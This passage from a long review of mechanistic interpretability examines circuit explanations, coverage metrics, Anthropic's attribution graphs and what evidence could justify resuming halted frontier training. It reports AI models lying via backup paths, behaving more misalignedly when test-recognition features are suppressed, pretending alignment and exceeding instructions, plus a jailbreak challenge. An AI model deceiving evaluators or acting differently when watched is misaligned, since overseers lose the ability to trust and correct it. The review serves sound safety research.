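- Keep only Mahale's circuits that can do the task alone, compare circuits of equal size, and test whether the connections they don't share help equally on each other's prompts.
- Calculate kappa for the Pythia circuits.
- Convert the Pythia circuits into Mahale's statements. If circuits that pass the transfer tests still give contradictory statements, the fault lies in the statements.

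The planned replication on Pythia-160m would make the two studies more similar, since that model is one of the five in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, but the tasks would still differ.

### Are several true explanations harmless?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool for predicting and controlling a model, and it doesn't matter if another explanation works equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare having several working explanations to classical mechanics, which physicists can write in a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian form. The two forms use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions in every experiment.

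Rival circuits, by contrast, usually make the same predictions on the test that both passed and different ones elsewhere. "*A* is enough to produce the output" and "*B* is enough to produce the output" are both true of the two-path model. The explanations contradict each other when each adds that the rest of the model isn't involved, as circuit explanations normally do. Suppose that the output is a lie instead of a copied digit. A developer who had found only path *A* could disable it, report the problem as fixed, and release a model that still lies through path *B*.

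A developer with thousands of analyses to choose from could submit the most reassuring explanation to an auditor, and every figure in it would be correct. Two auditors who used different reasonable settings might also reach conflicting conclusions and have no way to tell which was right.

An auditor may not need a unique explanation, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the set of explanations that pass, for instance "either path is enough", instead of picking one. An auditor could then check whether a conclusion holds under every explanation in the set. In the two-path model, "disabling *A* stops the output" is true under one of the three perfect circuits and false under the other two. "Disabling both stops the output" is true under all three, so the auditor can rely on it without knowing which circuit is right.

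Finding the set is the hard part, because nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Repeated searches give a sample of circuits, and keeping only the connections that most of these circuits share makes the result more stable. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the overlap between circuits for different frequency ranges from 37% to 66%. But repeating one search method finds only the routes it can detect, so every circuit in the sample could lack the same dormant backup.

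## How much of a large model's behaviour has been explained so far?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual outputs and judged that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is one of the few direct estimates for a large commercial model. Other published figures are much higher, mostly because they measure how much has been explained of something smaller than a model's whole behaviour.

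### A share of what?

Coverage is the share of a stated set of inputs or behaviours for which an explanation passes its test, so it depends on the set. The same figure of 80% could mean very different things:

| Share of | What 80% would mean | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in one task | The circuit passes on 8 of every 10 prompts of the kind tested | Other forms of the same task |
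| Tasks on a list | 8 of every 10 listed tasks have a circuit that passes | Anything not on the list |
| Variance in activations | The explanation reproduces 80% of how the activations vary | Small signals with a large effect on the output |
| Prediction loss | The explanation closes 80% of the gap between a disabled model and the original | Rare skills |
| Everything the model can do | The explanation covers 8 of every 10 abilities | Nobody can list the abilities, so nobody can calculate this share |

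The IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on nearly 99% of IOI prompts, but IOI is a tiny part of what the model can do. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) searched for new circuits on a slightly wider set of prompts, IOI variants in which the indirect object's name also occurs two or three times. The new circuits reused every component of the original, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped, respectively.

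This result supports the claim about location more than the claim about function. The simple rule for IOI discards any name that occurs twice, so in these variants it would discard both names. The same components must therefore be doing something the rule doesn't describe.

Measuring the explained share against a list of tasks takes in more of the model's behaviour, but researchers tend to list tasks with short answers that are easy to check. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Deceiving a user over a long conversation would be an example. They also warn that papers often report carefully selected examples and leave out failures and coverage statistics.

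For activations, the usual measure is

unexplained variance = average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first has a variance of 99, but no later component uses it. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the output. An explanation that reproduces only the first number accounts for 99% of the variance but none of the behaviour.

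Barez and colleagues also define "behavioural coverage" as the share of inputs on which replacing the identified components changes the result by at least a chosen amount. This measures how often the components matter, so a component that affects almost every result would have high coverage even if nobody could explain what it does.

Test results also depend on which part of the output researchers try to match. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly of early-layer nodes, could reconstruct the head of the output distribution, which is the set of tokens with the highest probabilities. A test of only those tokens could therefore favour a small subgraph more than a test of the whole distribution would.

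### Building a readable copy of the model

To explain more than a few hand-picked tasks, researchers need a method they can apply to any prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a six-step method of this kind at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on 18L, a small 18-layer model.

**1. Learn features.** Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x* is the residual stream at a layer, then

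feature activations = JumpReLU(*W*\_enc · *x*)

imitated MLP output at layer ℓ = sum, over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ, of *W*\_dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) · feature activations at ℓ′

*W*\_enc and *W*\_dec are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest version for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku has 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

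The second step replaces the original model's MLPs with these imitations, while attention works as usual. The result is called a replacement model. For 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

The researchers used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy tokens. The match could therefore be higher on ordinary text, and the test didn't cover the original model's mistakes.

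**3. Add error terms.** For a single prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the imitation's output. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would make up the whole difference even if the features did nothing.

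**4. Draw the graph.** The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Because of the freezing, each direct effect is a simple product:

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to another feature adds 0.6 to that feature's input. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain what produces the errors.

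Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

People look at the texts that activate each feature, decide what it represents, and combine similar features into groups.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for their first letters, which promote "DAG". "National" has little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their graphs cannot show.

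### How much of a graph is error

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

In a simple example, the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term. That feature gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error term.

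replacement score = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.76

Each step in a chain can introduce an error, so long chains lower the replacement score more than the completeness score. On one example prompt, the cross-layer method had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A version whose features each write to only one layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

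Cross-layer features raise the score partly by shortening the chains, and the shorter account may be less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer features, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other. Cross-layer features collapse the Copenhagen path into the first layer, and the graph no longer shows the reinforcement. If the original model uses this reinforcement, the graph with the shorter paths misrepresents the model.

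Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For another acronym, the figures were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The paper's simplified diagrams are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, automates some of the grouping and reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, but on only two circuits for recalling capitals.

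Both scores describe how influence flows through the local replacement model, but they don't measure faithfulness to the original model. A graph without any error terms would score 1 even if the original model reached its answer in another way.

### Checking the graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by intervening on the original model. They usually set a group of features to the opposite of their normal values, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

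When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, for example, the graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the 8 that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. These results support the claim that the paths are separate, but the graph did not predict the exact answer.

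In broader checks, the researchers found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

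Larger sets of features did slightly worse in this comparison, although they reconstructed activations better and improved the replacement and completeness scores. Improving those scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation gets closer to the original mechanism.

The case studies also used fairly lenient tests. The researchers froze attention during the interventions and typically reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They acknowledge that this validation is too coarse to check their graphs' much more detailed predictions.

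### A quarter of the prompts

The estimate of a quarter comes from a companion study, in which the same team applied the method to Haiku. The researchers said the share was hard to quantify precisely and that their published examples were successes. They chose the prompts and judged whether the insight was satisfying, so the figure does not come from a fixed test on a random sample. Even the successful graphs describe only part of the computation.

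The method does badly when the interesting step is determining where to attend, so its failures are probably not a random selection of prompts. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

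The researchers also could not trace what triggered Haiku's refusal of a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. Attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose, and this result suggests that such prompts may be among the hardest to explain.

A graph also shows only active features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognizes a name or a question. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why those features are inactive, so they have to add them to the graph by hand.

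All this takes more compute for larger models. Barez and colleagues say that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they call scaling to frontier models intractable. That may be too strong, since Anthropic trained them for Haiku, which it described as a frontier model at the time. But the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for 18L, even though Haiku's transcoders had three times as many features.

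Developers can use internal evidence without claiming to have explained a large share of a model's behaviour. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour increased in some evaluations when it suppressed internal features related to recognizing artificial tests. This is causal evidence about those features in those evaluations, and a developer can obtain it without knowing how the rest of the model works.

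### Feature circuits for a whole task

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (ICLR 2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues used features to explain whole tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output, and kept the features with the largest effects. As in attribution graphs, error terms represented the parts of the activations that the features did not capture.

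About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2, which has 2 billion. Circuits built from ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M and about 50,000 for Gemma-2 to reach half of the performance.

This comparison favours the feature circuits because an error term counts as one node, even though it can contain a lot of information. When the researchers removed the error terms in the residual stream, performance fell sharply. So the circuits were small and fairly faithful, but some of that faithfulness came from nodes that nobody could interpret.

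An incomplete explanation can still be useful. The same researchers started with a classifier that relied on gender to predict people's professions. After they removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job, the classifier relied on gender much less.

### Converting lost performance into training compute

When researchers replace a model's activations with a reconstruction made from features, the model's predictions usually get worse. The "loss recovered" metric can make this damage look small because its baseline is often a model that barely works. Researchers can also express the damage as the computing power needed to train an ordinary model that performs equally badly.

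The conversion relies on the regular way in which loss falls as training compute, *C*, increases. A simple version of the relationship is

loss = *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *A* and α come from fitting a curve to models of different sizes. Researchers measure the loss with the reconstruction in place, read off the amount of compute that gives this loss, and divide it by the compute used for the original model.

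In 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations at one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

An invented example shows how different this can look from loss recovered. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the baseline is 10.0 and α is 0.05. On this curve, cutting compute by 90% raises the loss to 2.24, so

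loss recovered = (10.0 − 2.24) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) = 97%

The same reconstruction therefore preserves 97% of the performance by one measure and 10% by the other. The second figure is a better guide to general ability, since models trained with a tenth of the compute tend to be noticeably less capable. But the calculation includes all 16 million features, whether or not anyone understood them, and the test covered only one layer, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI had explained 10% of GPT-4's behaviour.

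An explanation can omit a rare skill entirely and still score very well, even on compute-equivalent loss. Suppose a skill such as writing malware or recognizing a test matters for one token in 1,000, and omitting it raises the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss rises by only 0.003. In the example above, 99.96% of the loss would still be recovered, and equivalent compute would fall by about 3%.

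### Models built to be readable

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by training models that are easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each component interacts with only a few others.

They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks involving Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they mean-ablated as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss at a set target. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's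 output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type.

These circuits come much closer to a full explanation than an attribution graph does, but the tasks are simple and the models are small. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a different approach at the company Guide Labs. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts and used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, a special module splits the model's internal state into concepts, so that each logit is an exact sum:

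logit = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of unlabelled concepts + remainder

People can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes. But the sum of the concepts' contributions and the remainder explains only the last step. It shows how much a concept contributed to a word, not how the layers before the module determined that the concept applied. Like the match produced by error terms, the sum is exact by design, and the remainder can hold whatever the concepts don't capture.

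| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small research models | 8 billion parameters |
| What people can read | Whole circuits for 20 simple coding tasks | How concepts contribute to the output |
| Basis for calling it faithful | The task survives mean ablation of everything else | The contributions add up exactly by design |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for the same ability | Average benchmark scores within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute |

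The last figure for Steerling-8B comes from Guide Labs, and it doesn't isolate the performance loss due to interpretability, because the other models also had more training. To address this, the company separately compared models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. Madsen and colleagues report that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and conclude that the performance loss does not grow with scale. They also report that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and route more of each prediction through them.

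If loss fell as *C*^(−0.050) for ordinary models and as *C*^(−0.049) for readable ones, the extra compute that readable models need to catch up would keep growing with scale. The measured losses of matched models are therefore better evidence than the exponents. Madsen and colleagues predicted Steerling-8B's loss from smaller models to within 0.11. On the invented curve for GPT-4 above, an error of that size would correspond to about a factor of three in compute.

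### Do circuits typically explain 60–80% of behaviour?

Barez and colleagues write in their survey that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". They cite no study and present no data for this figure, and they don't define behavioural variance. The survey's measures of completeness are loss recovery, behavioural coverage and unexplained variance, and the last of these concerns activations.

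If "variance" has its usual statistical meaning, the claim is about how well a circuit predicts the differences between a model's outputs on different prompts. Most circuit studies don't report this, and readers can't calculate it from a faithfulness score. The model's average logit difference on IOI prompts is 3.56, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 on every prompt would have the published score of 87% but explain none of the variance. A circuit whose logit difference was always 2.00 below the model's would reproduce every difference between prompts but have a score of only 44%.

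The range doesn't fit faithfulness scores very well either, if it is meant as a rough summary of them, since the IOI circuit alone has scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100% under different tests. The range does resemble the replacement and completeness scores of 0.61 and 0.80 that Ameisen and colleagues give for one example graph, but that may be a coincidence, and those scores describe the influence of error terms on a single prompt.

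Even if 60–80% were a reliable average, it would apply only to behaviours for which somebody had published a circuit. Barez and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers report, with every result, what fraction of behaviours, features or computations they examined. In their example, researchers who have searched only the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores should say that they found no deception circuit there, not that the model has none.

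## What would a decision to resume training ask of this evidence?

Proposals for ending a halt in frontier AI training usually require experts to agree that further development would be safe, but don't specify what evidence should persuade them. When Anthropic delayed a training run in late 2026, it set goals for security and for alignment (making a model behave in line with human values and intentions), and it will decide for itself when it has met them. Circuit explanations could inform such decisions, but the conditions published so far rarely mention them.

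### Exit conditions in proposed agreements

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it.

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to implement such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the language model DeepSeek-R1. The halt could last for decades.

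Their case for a halt rests partly on the ignorance that circuit research tries to reduce. They write that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the treaty's three exit conditions: a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. None of these conditions mentions interpretability, so experts might reach that consensus because of interpretability research or because of a method that doesn't involve tracing circuits.

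Finke's paper on exit conditions reviews treaties on arms control, climate and the ozone layer, and finds none with criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

Finke then grades several types of condition for relaxing a limit on training compute, using four criteria. One is accuracy, which means that the condition tracks the real level of risk even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it without regard for its intent. Another is verifiability, which means that all parties can tell when they have met the condition. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves each state and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by national freedom.

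| Condition | Accuracy | National freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

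Interpretability comes under "progress in preparedness", the only type with high accuracy. One possible condition Finke sketches would require developers to produce a model above a set capability level whose outputs people can explain with an exhaustive set of intelligible features. A more ambitious version would require them to extract the algorithms from a model's weights and prove that those algorithms meet safety requirements. Finke notes that nobody has agreed on a precise form of the feature-based condition, and that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable.

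The grades seem generous for the feature-based condition. Scores depend so much on how researchers run the test that two governments could read the condition in good faith and disagree about whether a model had met it. If the condition were loosely worded, a company in a hurry could also meet it without learning much, by letting error terms supply whatever the features miss. A usable condition would at least have to limit those terms.

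Tests of behaviour are easier to specify. Finke describes one in which well-paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected model. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. The safeguards failed, but anyone could see that they had, whereas outsiders can't attack a circuit explanation in the same way unless the developer gives them access to the model's activations.

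Finke doesn't recommend any particular one of these preparedness conditions and considers none of them sufficient alone. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Postponing the choice is reasonable, since Finke expects that a survey of experts today would produce contradictory answers. But the five years could run out before anyone has a working test, and the parties could let the agreement end anyway.

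### The company pauses of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down, though he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

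The delay is meant to improve alignment and security, and Amodei said no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

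The most detailed accounts of Anthropic's work during the delay are Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and is revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments. It is continuing small-scale research and now trains and runs its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computing clusters.

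None of these measures tests whether anyone understands a model's internals. The closest is a check on the safety and "monitorability" of significant algorithmic advances before Anthropic uses them in training. Monitoring a model could involve examining its activations or reading the reasoning it writes out, and neither requires a circuit explanation.

Amodei writes that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. His proposals for legislation are less specific about interpretability. As Mynavi News summarises them, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model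 to improve the next generation, and regulators could block training if safety had not kept up with capability. Auditors could require causal tests under such a law, but the summary includes no requirement that they do so.

A decision like Anthropic's also faces a practical obstacle, because the next model doesn't exist yet and has no circuits to examine. Researchers could study its predecessor and argue that the new model will work in a similar way, or plan to stop the run at intervals and examine what it has produced so far. A developer that has halted a run partway is in a better position because it already has a partly trained model to test. But resuming the run changes the weights, so an explanation that passed before the restart may no longer be accurate a month later.

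In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models. He describes pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so.

Critics doubt that outsiders can currently confirm much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This suggests that the delay is real but that the public announcement was old news.

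Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he doesn't explain how he would find that out. In principle, good evidence about a model's internal workings could help him do so. But outsiders need access to the model to check that evidence independently, and thezvi argues in the same post that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

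On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). To help with a release decision like this, an explanation would have to predict when the model will exceed its instructions, but the published IOI circuits are worst at predicting failures.

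### The nearest legal duty

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to explain how a system works. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market. Under Annex IV, the documentation has to cover, among other things, the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimize.

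The Act doesn't define "general logic". A provider might write that the system is a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. That would be accurate, but it would also fit many models that behave quite differently. Another provider might submit a circuit for the behaviour that makes the system high-risk. Annex IV doesn't specify which of the two is adequate, how faithful a circuit would need to be, how much of the system's behaviour it should cover, or what to do when defensible analyses contradict each other, as they did in Mahale's study. It lists the general logic under design specifications, which suggests a description of what the developers built, whereas circuit research examines what training produced.

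Annex IV would not govern a decision to resume training. Its documentation duty arises when a provider markets a high-risk system or puts it into service, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. General-purpose models have separate documentation rules.

### Understanding as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A well-made safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this can no longer be assumed, because developers are under pressure to release quickly and AI tools can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands what they describe. They therefore want auditors to be able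 to assess that understanding directly.

They mean something broader than knowing a model's circuits. Whoever makes the decision should understand the decision, the reasons for framing it in that way, the argument that the system is safe, and the system in the setting where people will use it. The method produces two documents. The "Understanding Basis" has to show that the safety argument:

- holds together logically
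- rests on evidence
- agrees with outside sources, or explains why it doesn't
- uses only simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand.

The "Personal Understanding Statement" covers what the decision-maker understands. They should be able to explain each of the four subjects, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

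Circuit evidence would fit into the Understanding Basis as a simplification. The IOI circuit is true enough to explain how GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, but not to predict when it will pick the wrong one. A developer would have to state which of these uses the decision depends on. The comparison with outside sources would also make it harder to submit one convenient analysis, because the developer would have to explain why other competent analyses disagree.

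There is little evidence yet that the method works. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They report that they could apply the method to both, and that checking whether their understanding was sufficient led them to change the system and the safety argument. But they did not try out the tests they designed for a decision-maker's understanding. A board member might do well on such a test by learning the safety case thoroughly, even if the circuit analysis behind it was wrong.

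Barrett and colleagues also suggest that it may be useful to know that we can't understand a highly advanced AI. A board deciding whether to resume training could treat its list of things nobody understands about the model as evidence, and some of them might be serious enough to keep training halted.

### How much can interpretability carry?

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) makes one of the strongest cases for relying on interpretability. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models that could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. He argues that training rewards a model for appearing well behaved, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the model is aligned. Evidence from inside the model could serve as an independent check, provided that developers don't train the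 model to pass it.

Neel Nanda, co-author of the activation patching guide discussed earlier, disagrees about how reliable interpretability is. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide very high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and failing to find deception doesn't prove its absence. He would still use interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

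Barez and colleagues take a similar view. They argue that safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are not robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks.

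The value of an extra layer of testing depends on whether it misses the same models as the others. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal test each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous models pass both. If both tests miss the same models, 10% still pass, and the internal test has increased confidence without catching any more dangerous models. Nobody has measured this overlap for frontier models. Anthropic could not trace a disguised malware request in Haiku, which is a reason to expect some overlap, since odd prompts may defeat both kinds of test.

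Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large models can be understood by tracing their parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare these models to complex systems such as the weather or the brain, which nobody can fully explain that way. A large model has billions of weights or more, and they see no reason why its behaviour should reduce to an account short enough for a person to understand. They also argue that years of work have produced few practical results. They prefer to study broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and to control models through those patterns. This also requires looking inside the model, so they object mainly to explanations built up from small components.

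Much of the evidence about circuits supports their criticism. Anthropic's tracing worked on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the weight-sparse transformers with readable circuits are small and take a lot of compute to train. If resuming a frontier run required a full mechanistic explanation, the run would stay halted for a very long time.

A decision-maker may not need a full explanation. Anthropic's experiment with the test-recognition features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the company a reason to distrust good results in some evaluations. A similar result would give a developer grounds to keep a training run halted while it investigated. Finding no such effect would be much weaker grounds for resuming, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong features or missed a backup mechanism.

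## What score, on what share of behaviours, could support a claim of sufficient understanding?

Circuit researchers already use numerical cut-offs, but mainly to decide how large a circuit to keep. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of a model's behaviour when it predicts gendered words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses a cut-off of 85%. Both follow a 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues on the search method EAP-IG. The animacy study ranks the model's connections and keeps more and more of them until the faithfulness score reaches the target.

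A score just above 85% therefore mostly shows where the search stopped. The size of the circuit is more informative. Qwen 3 needed 1.74% of its connections to tell whether a sentence should continue with a living or a lifeless noun, while the other three models needed 7% to 13%. The study also kept only the prompt pairs that each model got right, 45% to 50% of the total, so the score doesn't cover the rest.

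Neither paper derives its threshold from the harm that an unexplained prompt could cause, or uses it to argue that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues, who propose a broader framework for evaluating explanations, admit that thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding" and need calibrating against evidence. For a score to support a decision, its threshold has to be derived from the failures that the decision-maker is willing to accept.

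### Working back from an acceptable risk

An average can hide a rare behaviour completely. Suppose an explanation misses a behaviour that occurs on a share *r* of prompts, and is perfect on all the others:

average score = (1 − *r*) × 100% + *r* × 0%

If *r* is 1 in 100,000, the average is 99.999%, but a model that receives 100 million prompts a day still produces the unexplained behaviour 1,000 times a day. An explanation could meet a cut-off of 85% and still miss a behaviour that occurs on 15% of prompts.

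Researchers could count failures instead, where a failure might be any prompt on which the circuit and the model give different answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. The 26-head IOI circuit disagrees with GPT-2 small on about 1 prompt in 80, so it would probably fail within the first few hundred tests.

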